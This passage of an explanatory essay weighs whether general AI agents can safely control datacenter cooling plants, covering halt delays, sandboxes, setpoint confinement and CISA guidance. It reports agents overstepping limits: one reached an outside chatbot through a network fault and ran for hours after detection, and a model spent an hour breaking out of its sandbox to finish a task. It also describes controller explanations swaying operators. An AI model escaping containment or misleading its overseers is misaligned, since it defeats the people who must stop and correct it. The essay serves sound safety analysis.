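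A 35-second delay is short compared with the time people may take to decide. On 20 September, an agent in a training exercise reached an outside chatbot through a fault in the environment's network settings. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Thirty-five seconds is well under 1 per cent of that time. OpenAI had not yet announced Control Room in September, so part of the delay may have come from slower ways of stopping the job. A faster switch still helps only if someone is willing to use it before the investigation is complete, or if software can use it without human approval.

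An agent that sends a command every five seconds could send seven more in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. At the same rate, a group of that size would send 70,000 commands in the 35 seconds before the halt took full effect. Stopping the model's output may not stop programs the agent has already started, so a halt system for production servers would need to deal with those too.

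### Can the agent affect its limits or its overseers?

The safeguards on the cooling and plasma controllers depended on the controllers being unable to take their operators into account or change their own limits. This was easy to overlook because it was completely true of both systems. None of the inputs to BCOOLER's networks described an operator or the chance of being switched off, and only people could edit BCOOLER's limits. TCV's network could only set voltages.

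Safeguards that work for a cooling or plasma controller don't automatically work for a general agent. Language models learn from text that describes monitoring, audits and computer security, so they can take oversight into account when they plan. An agent that administers servers may also have the permissions needed to change its own restrictions. The July incident shows that agents can get past controls meant to contain them, whatever their reason for doing so. OpenAI describes another model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could finish a task, where earlier models had given up. Engineers can't assume that a restriction will hold against a new model just because it held against the last one.

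Where the limits run therefore matters more than it did in cooling. AgentSpec's rules are easy to install because they run inside the framework that operates the agent. If the agent can also change files on the computer running that framework, the rules need protection from it, preferably by running on a different machine, as Google's local check did. Control Room's check is better protected because it is in the software that produces the model's output.

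日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI considers alignment (training a model to act as its developers intend) insufficient by itself to prevent harm at this stage. The company therefore puts three barriers around a research model: a sandbox that restricts its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test whether they can get out. None of the published cooling projects describes comparable testing.

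Such tests can find faults but can't show that none remain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that training should ideally have a safety case, as in other safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The company calls this an aspiration and says it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

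### Confining a general agent to setpoints

A supporter of transfer can reasonably reply that the agent should not have a command line. Instead, it would read the plant's sensors and propose values for BCOOLER's 12 settings. An ordinary program would then check the values, limit how fast they can change and send them to the plant. The agent would have no more authority than BCOOLER had, however general the model is.

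Suppose the chilled-water setpoint is 44°F, must stay between 40°F and 52°F, and can change by at most 1°F per step (an invented rate limit). If the model outputs 90°F, the program sends 45°F. If the model outputs a paragraph of text, the program finds no valid number and leaves the old controller running. These responses don't depend on why the model produced the output, or on whether it was a mistake.

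This restores most of the premises. The form limits the agent to actions that can be listed, the old rules remain as a fallback, and an air-cooled plant still warms slowly. The agent can't change its limits if it can act only through the form. If every command goes through the filter, the guarantees from control theory also apply again, since they don't depend on what kind of controller proposes the commands.

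But confinement doesn't fix the problems that cooling controllers already had. The plant still needs a filter that looks ahead. Faulty sensors may matter more, because an optimiser more capable than BCOOLER would probably find more gaps between what the sensors measure and what the operators want.

Explaining its decisions gives a controller another way to influence operators. *LC-Opt* includes language-model controllers for a simulated liquid-cooling plant that explain their decisions in plain language, and its developers asked human experts to judge the explanations. Such explanations could help an operator notice a mistake, but they could also persuade the operator to approve a bad command, since an explanation can be convincing without matching the plant's actual temperature. CISA warns that language models can make up plausible but false information, and says it is unclear whether current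 methods for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants. Operators should therefore compare any advice with measurements that the agent did not supply or summarise.

#### What current trials show

Some research on language-model control already uses a narrow interface. *ThermoLLM* (2026), a paper on language-model control of multi-zone buildings, cites DARLIN, which uses Google's Gemini model to choose cooling setpoints for a simulated five-zone office. DARLIN's developers evaluated it across 15 climate zones. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) similarly has a language model, trained to reason in steps, control how much air each zone receives.

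A simulated office is a reasonable place to start, but it doesn't test the problems that gave BCOOLER's engineers the most trouble, such as mismatched units and conflicting thermometer readings. Nobody seems to have published a trial comparable to BCOOLER's in which a language model controls a real cooling plant.

#### What confinement costs

A general agent limited to BCOOLER's 12 settings can save only the energy that those settings affect. To save more, a language model would have to find savings that BCOOLER's ordinary neural networks missed. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input doesn't always produce the same output. That makes them harder to test than TCV's network, whose output doesn't vary in this way. CISA also tells owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job, and for choosing setpoints,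 one often will.

General agents are attractive mainly for work that goes beyond adjusting setpoints. If a water valve sticks, an agent limited to setpoints can send colder water to compensate. An agent with more access could find the fault in the maintenance records, move computing jobs away from the warm aisle, order the part and correct the control program. Each of these actions needs a different kind of safeguard.

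| What the agent may do | Benefit when the valve sticks | Protection still available |
|---|---|---|
| Read data only | Diagnoses the fault and recommends a repair | A person decides whether to act |
| Choose setpoints within ranges | Keeps the aisle cool until morning | Clamp, filter, fallback controller |
| Propose changes to the control program | Corrects how the plant responds to stuck valves | Tests on a copy, then an engineer's approval |
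| Run any command on the servers | Moves jobs and repairs related software | Sandbox, monitoring, halt system, backups |

Engineers can guarantee the protection in the second row if they know the plant well enough. The protection in the last row depends mostly on detecting harm and stopping it in time. Between those rows, a person has to review each change, which uses some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

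The published guidance favours the upper rows. CISA uses a common model of industrial networks that runs from sensors and motors at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. CISA says predictive machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the plant. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI system has no standing connection back in. In their detailed monitoring example, a system that predicts when equipment needs maintenance can read the plant's data but cannot change anything.

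According to the agencies' guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used" to make safety decisions. Choosing an efficient setpoint is arguably not a safety decision if another system enforces the allowed range, though choosing that range is. A plant owner could therefore let a language model choose only setpoints without contradicting that advice, but the agencies also want a person involved in active control, which counts against letting the model act alone. That second recommendation may be too strict for slow plants with strong fallbacks, since BCOOLER and Google's 2018 system both acted without approval for each command and had good reported results.

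The guidance is voluntary. It is based on the agencies' judgement and contributions from companies such as BP and Cisco, and includes no trials of its own. It specifies no acceptable rate of failures or false alarms, but it recommends testing on non-production equipment first, setting thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation, and keeping logs that distinguish the AI system's actions from those of people and other machines. An owner could adopt all three for any learned controller.

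Confinement may also be hard to maintain because the owner benefits from relaxing it. Google's engineers planned to widen their controller's operating range as the technology matured. OpenAI loosens its restrictions in stages. Once a model passes the review for internal use, employees can use it outside the research sandbox, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI calls this a large change in risk and then relies less on isolation and more on alignment, monitoring and software that blocks dangerous requests. When staff use its coding assistant, OpenAI generally requires an automatic reviewer that sends potentially risky actions back to them.

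A plant owner could widen an agent's access one tool at a time, checking the five premises again for each, even if the tool seems unrelated to cooling. For example, moving computing jobs changes how much heat the servers produce, so if the agent could move jobs, the temperature filter's forecasts would need to include its planned moves. Someone would also have to decide what happens to a half-moved job when an operator stops the agent.
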